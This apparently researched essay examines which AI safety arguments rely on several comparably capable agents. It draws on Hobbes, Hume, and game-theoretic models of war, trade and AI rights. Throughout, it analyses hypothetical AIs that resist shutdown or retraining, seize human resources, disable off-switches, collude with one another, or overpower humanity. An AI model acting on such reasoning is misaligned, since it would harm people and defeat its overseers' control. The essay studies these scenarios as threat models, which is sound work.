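# Which AI safety arguments depend on several comparably capable agents

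## What does it mean for a safety argument to need several comparable agents?

Some arguments about how to keep AI from causing serious harm assume that several agents exist and that none is far stronger than the rest. An agent here is anything that pursues goals and can act on them, whether an AI system, a company, a state or a person. For example, a powerful AI might leave people in peace because it gains more from trading with them than from robbing them, because other AIs would resist it, because a second system inspects its work, or because rival companies and states would punish an owner who used it recklessly. Proponents often don't state this assumption. Other safety arguments are about the AI itself, including what goals it has, how well its developers understand it, and whether anyone can switch it off.

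The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar when a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) shapes the future, and multipolar when several do so through cooperation or conflict. They think a multipolar outcome is probably safer for humanity, and they model which outcome occurs as a race between the leader's attack and the follower's defence. The terms also apply to companies and states, so a market with one dominant AI developer is unipolar and a world with two evenly armed powers is multipolar.

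The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position of superiority that would let its holder dominate the world completely. In practice, that means a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. The lead required depends on circumstances, since technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, so a multipolar world, in which no agent can dominate the rest, could still contain agents able to cause a catastrophe.

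### Number, parity and independence

"Balance" conflates three conditions. Number means more than one agent of the relevant kind exists. Parity means the agents are close enough in capability for each to seriously harm or hinder the others, or to detect their errors. Independence means their goals, errors and decisions are not all the same or coordinated.

A company might run a thousand copies of one AI model and have them review each other's work. This arrangement meets the conditions of number and parity, since there are many copies and none is more capable than another, but the copies are not independent. If the model overlooks a certain kind of error one time in ten, copies that fail on the same inputs will all miss it one time in ten, whether there are two of them or a thousand. Two different reviewers with the same failure rate, but whose failures were unrelated, would both miss it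 only one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). The copies would also share any goal that the developers did not intend the model to have.

Parity can fail while the other conditions hold. One system may be so far ahead of several others, which differ from it in design, owner and goals, that they can neither harm it nor understand what it is doing.

It is harder to remove only the condition that there are several agents, because a lone agent has no other agent of its kind to match or differ from. It can happen when the agents are of different kinds, as when one advanced AI faces human institutions strong enough to shut it down. The AI and the institutions are independent and comparably powerful, but a plan that relies on AIs policing other AIs would lack a second AI.

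A headcount also doesn't settle how many agents there are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton could form without conquest. All sufficiently advanced individuals might come to hold the same values, or a single moral code might spread because its followers favor one another, until everyone else would benefit from joining. In either case, he would count the whole population as one agency. A singleton can also contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The closest concern in AI safety is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate even though their developers intended them to check or compete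 with one another.

### The replacement test

We can test whether an argument needs several comparably capable agents by writing out its premises and checking which, if any, become false in two cases. In the first, one dominant agent replaces the several. In the second, there are still several agents, but they act as one. A premise that fails shows what the argument depends on. For example, the premise that a rival would retaliate depends on parity between the agents, and the premise that a second reviewer would catch what the first one missed depends on their independence.

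*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives three arguments that a greedy superintelligence would stop short of taking everything from people. One rests on competition, one on the superintelligence's own interest in what people produce, and one on trading on credit, for a superintelligence with no long-term stake in people. The argument from competition assumes that several superintelligences exist and that humans can flee from a harsh one to a milder one, which tempers all of them. It fails if there is only one superintelligence, because humans then have nowhere to flee, or if the rivals agree on common terms, because fleeing then gains nothing. The argument from self-interest doesn't need rivals, since it assumes a monopolist that spares people because it lives off their output and has a stake in that output continuing. If an argument's premise fails, the argument no longer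 supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason, such as the monopolist's self-interest in this example.

Some safety arguments don't depend on other agents, so they still hold when one system is far more capable than the rest. One example is the argument that an AI system is safe because its developers have verified, by a method they rightly trust, that its goals are good. This argument assumes that the goals are good, that the system will keep them, and that it is competent enough to act on them without blundering. All three premises still hold if the system becomes stronger than everything else on Earth. Similarly, for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the chance that a unipolar outcome is safe is roughly the chance that the one superintelligence is aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's.

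An argument can pass the test and still be unsound. This one depends heavily on the verification, because if the developers are wrong about the system's goals, no remedy remains. Bostrom points out that when one state goes bad, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, and that none of these protections would operate against a bad singleton. The verification may also need a balance among agents. If the developers verify the system's goals by having other AIs audit it, the argument that the audit is reliable needs to pass the same test separately.

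### Balance between whom?

Capabilities may be balanced between humans and AIs, between AIs, between companies, or between states, and balance at one level does not guarantee balance at another. Two companies may be evenly matched while both have systems that outclass every human. Ten companies may compete for customers while all building on one supplier's model, in which case their products share that model's errors and any hidden goals. Conversely, a company without rivals could train several systems separately and have them monitor each other. Two states can deter one another while each has only one serious AI developer, which leaves neither government with a domestic alternative.

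An argument therefore needs a label for who must be comparable to whom, and in what respect. These are the arguments to test:

| Argument | Who must be comparable | In what respect |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with humans keeps a powerful AI peaceful | Humans and AIs | Ability to make seizure cost more than purchase |
| Many AIs restrain one another | AIs and other AIs | Power to resist or punish |
| AI systems check other AI systems | The checking AI and the one under review | Ability to detect errors and deception |
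| Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge | The two debaters | Skill at finding flaws in the other's case |
| Rivals hold one another in check | Companies; states | Power to compete or retaliate |
| Wide access to AI protects defenders | Attackers and defenders | Quality of the AI each can use |

### Hobbes on equality

The idea that social order rests on rough equality is much older than computers. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that people are by nature too nearly equal for anyone to claim a benefit that others may not claim as well. He grants that some are visibly stronger or quicker, but argues that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.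 He finds minds even more equal, because prudence is only experience, and people who attend equally to the same things for the same time gain equal experience of them. Equality here is a matter of what people can do to each other, which is very close to parity as defined above. Epoché Magazine's *Thinking the Political with Thomas Hobbes* quotes another of his books, *De Cive*, which defines equals as those "who can do equal things one against the other".

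Hobbes argues that equality leads to war. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each has reason to fear the other, and the sensible course is to strike first and keep subduing people until no one left is powerful enough to endanger him. The way out is a common power that keeps everyone in awe, and people have reason to consent to one because nobody can win alone. Parity gives them a motive to make an agreement, but something else has to enforce it, so anyone who cites Hobbes for the view that comparable AIs would live in peace is using only half of his argument.

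Hobbes also noticed that power can be balanced between kings but not between a king and any one of his subjects. He writes that kings stand in "the state and posture of gladiators", with forts, guns and spies trained on their neighbours. Their subjects still escape the misery of a war between individuals, because this posture upholds their industry.

Later in the book, in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes in effect applies the replacement test to his own theory. By nature everyone had a right to rule everyone else. Since nobody could secure that right by force, safety required people to give it up and set up a sovereign by common consent. Had there been a man of irresistible power, Hobbes says, there would have been "no reason why he should not by that power have ruled", at his own discretion. Such a man could have secured the right by force, so the argument for consent would no longer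 hold. Hobbes uses this case to explain God's dominion over mankind.

In Hobbes's account, the weak can combine against the strong, so an agent stronger than each of its rivals individually would not end the equality he describes. Only an agent that could beat all the others together would end it, which is what a decisive strategic advantage amounts to. This also makes the independence condition more precise. Agents that restrain a stronger one may have to coordinate with each other, but they must not coordinate with the agent they are restraining.

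Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes meant equality as a fact, that humans are equally able to destroy one another, or as a fiction that people must accept if they want to live in peace. Burgos Casas, in *Equality in Hobbes and its dual nature*, defends the first, classical reading with some concessions to the second. The difference matters once a much stronger agent arrives, because a claim about mutual vulnerability can stop being true, while a useful fiction lasts as long as the stronger party has some reason to go along with it.

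### Hume on justice between unequals

A century after Hobbes, the Scottish philosopher David Hume returned to irresistible power, this time held by human beings. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he sets out to show that justice, which he discusses mainly as respect for property, exists only because it is useful. He does this by describing circumstances in which it would have no use. People would have no reason to divide goods into mine and yours if nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared for others as much as for himself. After a shipwreck, people can seize whatever will save them, whoever owned it before, without committing a crime.

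Hume then imagines a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that its members could not resist us and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not bind us, and they could have no property that we had to respect. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, they would keep their possessions only by our permission, and only our compassion would restrain us. Since using this power would never inconvenience us, rules to limit it would be useless and would never arise. Hume says such dealings are not society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

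The word "useless" is disputable, because a rule that protected the creatures would be extremely useful to them. Hume's inference holds only if what counts is the rule's usefulness to those who could break it without penalty.

He gives three examples. He says animals are plainly in this situation. Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted" them to imagine that the same was true there, and so to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity, but his wording treats the belief as a delusion. He says women in many nations suffer a similar slavery, which men have the bodily force to maintain "when united", but women are commonly able to break the men's confederacy and win a share in the rights of society. Men's dominance in this last case depends on their acting together, so it weakens when they stop, although no individual has become any stronger.

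Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks that relations between men and women led Hume to write the passage. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had named only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice, and the *Enquiry* adds the limit on inequality. She takes the relevant equality to be the ability to make others feel one's resentment. She also sees a gap in the argument, because the powerless might benefit from rules they had no part in making, as children can when adults' laws give them rights. She suggests that Hume's claim is most defensible if it means that the weak cannot depend on the rules of the strong to protect them, even though those rules may happen to do so.

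Critics such as Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum object that protecting the weak from the strong is one of the main purposes of justice. In reply, Cruise (2020) argues in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* that Hume's condition is interdependence, not equal strength. He observes that Hume defends each condition of justice by describing the extremes on either side of it, such as abundance and famine. Two paragraphs after the helpless creatures, Hume describes the opposite extreme, people so self-sufficient that none needs any other, and finds justice pointless there too. The two cases differ in dependence rather than strength. Cruise adds that many animals are at least as strong as humans but, in his view, lack the capacity to communicate, coordinate and hold others to account, and so can't take part in projects that benefit both sides. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*,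 also defends Hume against Barry and Nussbaum, and denies that Hume built a theory of justice as mutual advantage into these conditions.

Cruise is persuasive about the self-sufficient people but less so about the creatures. He holds that only the creatures could gain from dealing with us, though Hume describes them obeying our commands and giving up things we want, so we gain too. But they cannot make us feel their resentment when we wrong them. The text fits best if justice requires both that the parties have some use for each other and that each can make the other feel its resentment when wronged.

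The two readings give different answers when a strong party still needs a weak one. Imagine an AI that no human force could stop but that still relied on human workers to run its power stations. On the equal-strength reading, justice has already lapsed. On Cruise's reading, it could survive until machines replaced the workers, provided people could still hold the AI to account. The monopolist superintelligence that lives off human output is the same kind of case, because it depends on people far weaker than itself.

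Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports Barry's remark that humans might be in the position of Hume's creatures if they met a species with advanced technology, and that on Hume's principles justice would then lapse even among humans. The last step seems too quick, because people who are all helpless against the newcomers can still resist and resent each other, so the balance of power among them would remain.

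We would then have only the newcomer's gentle usage to protect us. As in the argument from a single system with good goals, the weaker side's safety would depend on the stronger side's character and not on anything the weaker side could do. Zagorac thinks this is better than no protection, but insufficient. Humanity in Hume's sense extends to every creature whose suffering we can feel, but people rarely act on it beyond a narrow circle, and he treats most such acts as admirable rather than obligatory. Humanity also gives the weak no claim when their interests conflict with those of the strong, and it can be paternalistic. In an example Zagorac takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge, well-meaning, technologically advanced travellers find rational beings on a doomed planet and move them, against their will, to another where they will live just as well. A dominant AI with kindly goals could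 treat people the same way, so its developers would have to verify both whether it wishes people well and what it does when they refuse its help.

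## Would trade with humans keep a powerful AI peaceful?

The creatures in Hume's example had only the kindness of the strong to protect them. A powerful AI's self-interest might also protect people, if the AI gained more from buying what they produce than from taking what they own. This hope usually rests on comparative advantage, the principle the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from foreign trade even if it makes everything more efficiently than its partners.

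### Comparative advantage and seizure

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or 100 meals, and a person can make 1 design or 10 meals. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up one design for every meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If they trade at half a design per meal, both gain. The person cooks for an hour and trades the 10 meals for 5 designs, instead of making 1 design. The AI spends three minutes on the 5 designs and gets meals that would have taken it six minutes.

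The AI would still gain from the trade if it became a thousand times faster at both tasks, because making a meal itself would still mean giving up one design. However, the time it saved would shrink from three minutes to about a fifth of a second.

All this shows only that trading is better than each side working alone, and it leaves out theft. The person needs land and energy to live and work, and the AI might have its own use for them. Trading gets the AI 10 meals for 5 designs, but it could make 5 meals itself in the time those designs take, so it gains only 5 meals from the trade. If it could use the person's land and energy to make more than 5 meals in that hour, it would do better by seizing them. This assumes that the AI would lose nothing in seizing them and would be certain to succeed.

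*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which seizure is far more tempting. A person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps a video for two hamburgers, both get what they want for half the energy. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used for one. According to the essay, if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted only a day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. That figure ignores the trade the AI would lose by failing. A day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules and a day's seizure would bring it 1,000,000, so it would need at least one chance in a thousand. The person is still in great danger unless the AI would lose much more than the trade if it failed.

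Ricardo also assumed that each side could refuse to trade and live on its own resources. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders the people there to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still give each country the work it does relatively best, but the Portuguese would benefit only if the dictator wanted them to. Horses were in a similar position when cars arrived, because they had never chosen to trade with their owners and could not opt out. Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage, so even people whom nobody coerces may not earn enough to live on if they have no land of their own.

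### Giving AIs the right to trade

Trade can therefore protect people only if something else makes seizure difficult or damaging for the AI, or makes peace unusually valuable. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could help. They start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A company would want to shut down or retrain an advanced AI whose goals differed from its own, and the AI would have reason to resist, because it couldn't pursue its goals once shut down. Police and governments would side with the company, so the AI would have reason to disempower people in general. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. An attacker tries to disable its opponent permanently, because a surviving opponent would strike back.

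Salib and Goldstein assign illustrative payoffs to each outcome, first under present law and then with the rights they propose:

| Outcome | Without rights | With rights to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights for the AI, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. An AI that expects humans to ignore it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If it expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each. The exact numbers don't matter, but their order reflects the assumptions that fighting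 destroys resources and that attacking is better than being attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted could help, but only within narrow limits. Humans might make the AI work for them and leave it slightly better off than if it rebelled, giving it 1,500 and keeping 3,500. But if a lone attacker gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Humans would also lose whatever the right gave the AI, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would honour the right for long.

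Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to punish the winner. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to damage it. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could gain by attacking.

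The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think that cooperation is the rational choice because both sides gain so much more from it, and that humans could show their intentions by granting AIs rights early. How confident an AI must be that humans will cooperate depends heavily on the size of the gain. If peace is worth 5,001 to each side, the AI should cooperate only if it is 99.9% sure that humans will too. If peace is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 deals, it needs to be only 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17% is enough.

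The model also favours peace by counting future deals at full value. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would simply mean that more deals were needed, but a steep enough discount would make even an endless series of deals worth too little. Deals worth 3 each add up to more than 5,000 only if the AI discounts each one by less than 0.06% relative to the one before. With one deal a day, that limit is about 20% a year, and it must also cover any risk that trade will end.

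Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on the number of deals not being fixed. If both sides knew that human work would lose its value on a certain date, each would have reason to attack shortly before it. Each would expect this and so have reason to attack sooner, and so on back to the present.

A more serious problem is that the winner's 5,000 never grows. An AI that won a war could use the captured resources to produce more, just as it could reinvest its earnings from trade. Peace would then be more profitable only if those resources were worth more to the AI in human hands than in its own. Whether they would be is the same question as in the example of the meals.

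There is some evidence from human societies that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of these conflicts have similar abilities, so these findings are weak evidence about how trade would affect an AI that could do without its partners.

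### How strong can the AI be?

Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that humans and AIs are comparably powerful, but not that there are several AIs. Their model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". They say this may be realistic, because copies of one AI that shared its goals and coordinated would act as a single decision-maker. The argument would therefore still hold if one AI replaced all the others, as long as humans could still hurt it.

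Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three classes by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems cover the wide range in between. They have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a war. Rights can make a difference only to systems in this middle range. Salib and Goldstein concede that a high-power system would have no incentive to cooperate, and write of that case, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to fall into this class. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked too quickly for people to destroy their own resources out of spite.

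An AI might be able to steal from people well before it could defeat them. In the simplest model in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, an AI that does not care about human welfare wants zinc, which people own. It buys the zinc if people would punish theft, but they will punish theft only if they would lose less by doing so than they lose from the theft itself. If punishing the AI would bring them large losses, it could therefore keep stealing small amounts.

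Salib and Goldstein also use an example to show how the balance of power affects what each side can demand. A war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each therefore expects to get 40% from fighting, and they can share the 20% saved by not fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the general rule. If the AI would win with probability p, and war would destroy a fraction c of all resources, the AI can expect a share of p(1 − c) from fighting. It will accept peace only if it gets at least that much, which leaves humans at most 1 − p(1 − c). Humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − c) from fighting, so they will accept no less than that.

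Neither paper works through a very uneven war, but the same formula applies:

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least the AI would accept | Least humans would accept | Most humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 36% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

A peaceful agreement is possible in every row, because the two sides can share whatever the war would have destroyed. But in the last row people could keep only about 2%. They could keep much more in the row above, where the AI is just as likely to win but the war would destroy 20%. If the AI were certain to win, people could keep at most c, the share the war would destroy, so their protection would come from the damage they could do.

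Trade can raise these limits. If peaceful trade added 10% to total resources, people in the last row could keep up to 12% of the original amount instead of 2%. The size of this gain depends on how useful human work is to the AI.

The two sides must also roughly agree on who would win. Goldstein expects this to be difficult, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, humans and AIs have never fought a war, and they may interpret the same evidence differently. If both are too optimistic, their demands may add up to more than there is to divide. The formula implies that they can still reach an agreement if their estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by no more than c/(1 − c). If war would destroy 20% of resources, their estimates can be 25 percentage points apart. If it would destroy only 1%, they can be only about one point apart, so a small misjudgement could start the war.

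### Would a superintelligence spare Earth some sunlight?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because there is so much more elsewhere. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his essay on this, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, a share Yudkowsky represents as $77. He says comparative advantage doesn't imply that Earth could use that $77 to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could itself. He makes the same point about Europeans' dealings with Native Americans, whose labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

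This is the same problem as with the meals, on a much larger scale. The post about horses largely agrees with Yudkowsky, but says that comparative advantage doesn't apply in these cases, rather than that it fails, because the weaker side can't opt out. A superintelligence could probably force people to work for it even if they could make better use of the sunlight than it could.

Salib and Goldstein think the answer depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, it has reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, since they need energy to live. But people don't need advanced computer chips to live. An AI that was short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, so that it could use its chips for more valuable work, and pay them in energy. A more capable AI might build fusion reactors and end its own energy shortage. This argument is reasonable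 while chips are the bottleneck, but chip factories also need energy, land and materials, so an AI short of chips might still want what people have.

Another reply is the argument from self-interest in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, in which a dominant AI lives off what people produce. It would tax people instead of taking everything if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. Here S is its gain the first time it takes everything, s is its gain in each later period, T is the tax it could collect each period, and δ is the value it places on the next period relative to this one. An AI that expects to exist indefinitely should be patient, with δ close to 1, so the paper predicts that it would choose taxation.

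This works only if s is smaller than T. If the AI could produce more on Earth with its own machines than it could collect in tax, s would be larger than T, and the condition would fail for every δ below 1. Yudkowsky is describing this situation. Patience would then give the AI more reason to seize Earth, because it would care more about the extra output in later years. Taxation might not be good for people anyway. The paper accepts that the same logic covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy so that they can work.

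The risk of war is a stronger answer to Yudkowsky than the value of human work. An AI that already controlled the rest of the Sun's output would gain only one part in two billion by taking Earth's share. If attacking Earth carried even a slightly higher chance than that of losing everything, the AI would do better to leave it alone. But leaving people alone would also be risky, because they might build a rival AI. The AI might therefore decide to disarm people even if it had no use for their sunlight.

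Sparing Earth would also use so little of an AI's resources that it might do so if it cared about people even slightly. People's safety would then depend on the AI's goals rather than on having something to trade.

### Bargains when power is shifting

Two sides may both prefer a bargain to war and still be unable to rely on it. Goldstein argues that this is especially likely between humans and AIs because AIs' capabilities can grow quickly. AIs improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. An AI that accepted a bargain today could demand better terms once it was stronger. Humans who foresaw this might attack while they still had a good chance of winning, and the AI might attack first to stop them. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from becoming more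 powerful.

Suppose that humans and an AI are dividing resources that will last ten years, and that a war at any time would destroy 20% of what remains. The AI has a 50% chance of winning now, but will have a 90% chance after the first year. If humans fight now, they can expect 40% of the resources in each of the ten years, worth the same as everything for four years. If they wait, they can hope for at most everything in the first year and 28% in each of the other nine, worth only 3.52 years, so they do better to fight now.

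Both sides would prefer a steady split of 45% for humans and 55% for the AI, since each expects only 40% from a war now. But the AI can't credibly promise to keep to this split, because after the first year it could expect 72% from a war. This problem arises even with perfect information on both sides. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps in AI capability would be particularly dangerous.

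Salib and Goldstein are partly right that trade avoids this trap by making both sides richer. In the ten-year example, humans would have reason to wait if trade added about 5% to resources every year and humans kept all of that gain. If humans expected the AI to have a 99% chance of winning a later war that destroyed only 1%, trade would have to add about 28%. Trade would add nothing once the AI no longer needed human work, which is also likely to be when it was strongest.

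Trade could also make the AI stronger. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI might spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or improving itself until it no longer had any reason to cooperate. The rights that let it trade would then have delayed the war until humans had no chance of winning. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. The law would also bar AIs that trade from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons, and it might require them to record how they used computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI towards overpowering humanity, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

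Salib and Goldstein would also preserve the value of human work. The law might bar AIs from improving at some tasks that people still do more efficiently, although people would then miss out on the benefits of better AIs. People might also learn skills that complement those of AIs, or improve their own abilities with technology such as brain implants.

Finally, humans could invest in ways to make an attack more harmful to the AI that launches it. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that would work only some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. Losing these chips would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. In the formula, such a system would raise c even if it didn't help humans win. It would deter an AI only if the AI believed it would work, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it before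 attacking.

Goldstein points out that an agreement to install an off-switch would shift power towards humans. An AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it would be hard to find a compromise it would accept. If humans instead allowed an AI to improve itself a little, they would be the ones in a weaker position later. Humans would have a much better chance of introducing limits like an off-switch before AIs were strong enough to refuse them.

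### Compromise between human groups

Goldstein takes his model from research on wars between humans, and the same arithmetic applies to groups of people who want different things for the future. If AI gave one group a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources, that group would have no selfish reason to leave the others more than about 2% of the resources. A group that expected a rival to gain such a lead would have reason to attack first.

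Differences in values can make compromise easier. If one group mainly wanted to preserve nature on Earth and another wanted to settle other planets, each could give up something it cared little about. Human groups also share customs that limit their wars, such as sparing civilians and not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs could rely on such customs, since an AI might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return.

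Making AIs loyal to people would not remove the need for compromise. Salib and Goldstein observe that if two groups in conflict each had an AI that faithfully served its group's interests, the AIs would be in conflict too.

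## Would many AIs restrain one another in ways that protect humans?

An AI that no longer needed human workers might still be restrained by other AIs. Suppose many AIs exist, each with its own goals, and none could overpower all the others. Some might side with people. The AIs might also need laws, and the same laws could protect people. If one AI went badly wrong, the others might stop it, which would give developers another chance.

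### Advocates among the AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the survivor is aligned. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is more likely to survive in this second case, provided that the aligned AIs amount to a "critical mass". Even if they don't, people might gain some influence by joining a coalition of AIs, as small states do in international politics. Their conclusion is tentative, because people could also die in wars between AIs.

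If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But developers might train all ten by the same recipe, so that either all of them are aligned or none are. The chance would then be 10%, the same as with a single AI. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* considers something like this quite plausible, because the AIs might all be copies of one base model, or different models that developers trained in similar ways.

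The figure of 65% also assumes that one aligned AI is enough. The table gives the chance of having enough aligned AIs among ten if people need more than one:

| Aligned AIs needed | Ten separate recipes | Two recipes, five AIs each | One recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 19% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If people need three advocates, ten independent AIs are less likely to protect them than one dominant AI. Adding more AIs doesn't solve this, because among a thousand independent AIs, the aligned share would almost certainly be between 7% and 13%. People would be safe if 5% were enough, but in serious trouble if they needed 20%. So the thought experiment supports a world of many AIs only if a tenth of them is enough to protect people.

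If only one of ten AIs cared about humans, and it had a tenth of the power, whether it could protect them would depend on what it had to do. If the AIs divided resources in proportion to their power, it could claim a tenth of the resources, which is far more than people need to live. But if any of the other nine could release a disease that killed people and left machines unharmed, that AI would have to stop or deter all nine. The others could also threaten people to extract concessions from it.

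Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, considers a version in which no AI has to be perfectly aligned. Developers build a vast number of AIs that each approximate human values, with random mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated and the AIs bargain as equals, the mistakes cancel and the AIs' consensus matches what people want. McCluskey thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly unrelated mistakes. Averaging over a hundred AIs would cut the typical error to a tenth if the mistakes were independent. But if half the variance in their mistakes came from a common source, such as shared training data, about 71% of the error would remain no matter how many AIs took part.

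### Sheltering under the AIs' laws

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs value. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living among advanced robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and needs neighbours who respect property, but doesn't need to share their outlook on life. If the robots applied the same law to people as to one another, people could live comfortably on their savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modern methods of preventing war and theft rely on commitments and monitoring far more than on empathy. He recommends that people and robots live among one another under the same institutions, so that many natural alliances include both.

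Whether many AIs would restrain one another in ways that protect humans depends on a balance among them. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes Hanson's later account of the likely future, a "lawful capitalism" in which the best AIs in each area have many similarly able competitors. A commenter on the 2009 post objects that such a market would not survive under a singleton, and might exist only if AIs were plentiful and competed with one another.

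Katja Grace explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* how law could protect people who have no power. She treats law as a promise by the members of a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. To rob a minority safely, a plotter must win over members who hold most of the group's power before anyone reports the plot. Those members also have reason to refuse, because robbing one minority would make it easier for everyone to imagine robbing another, which could include many of them.

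In this account, the law can protect even weak victims as long as enough powerful agents uphold it. The number of powerful agents matters more than the victims' weakness, because three AIs that together held half of all power could conspire much more easily than a million AIs with the same share. Grace also warns that some of the law's stability today may come from human empathy and conformity, which AIs might lack.

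Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that AIs that owned property would have a reason to leave people's property alone. Assadi compares them to the other 49 American states, which don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth even though they could amend the constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. Assadi's main explanation is that nobody's property would feel safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if AIs have no use for human labour, whereas Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights depends on AIs wanting to trade with people.

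How much fear this would take depends on how much people own. Suppose that people own a share h of all wealth, and that the AIs could seize it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. An AI would still do better to refuse if the seizure raised its own risk of later losing everything by more than h. The added risk would have to exceed 10% if people owned 10% of the world's wealth, but only 1% if they owned 1%. People would therefore be safer owning a modest share of the world's wealth than owning half of it.

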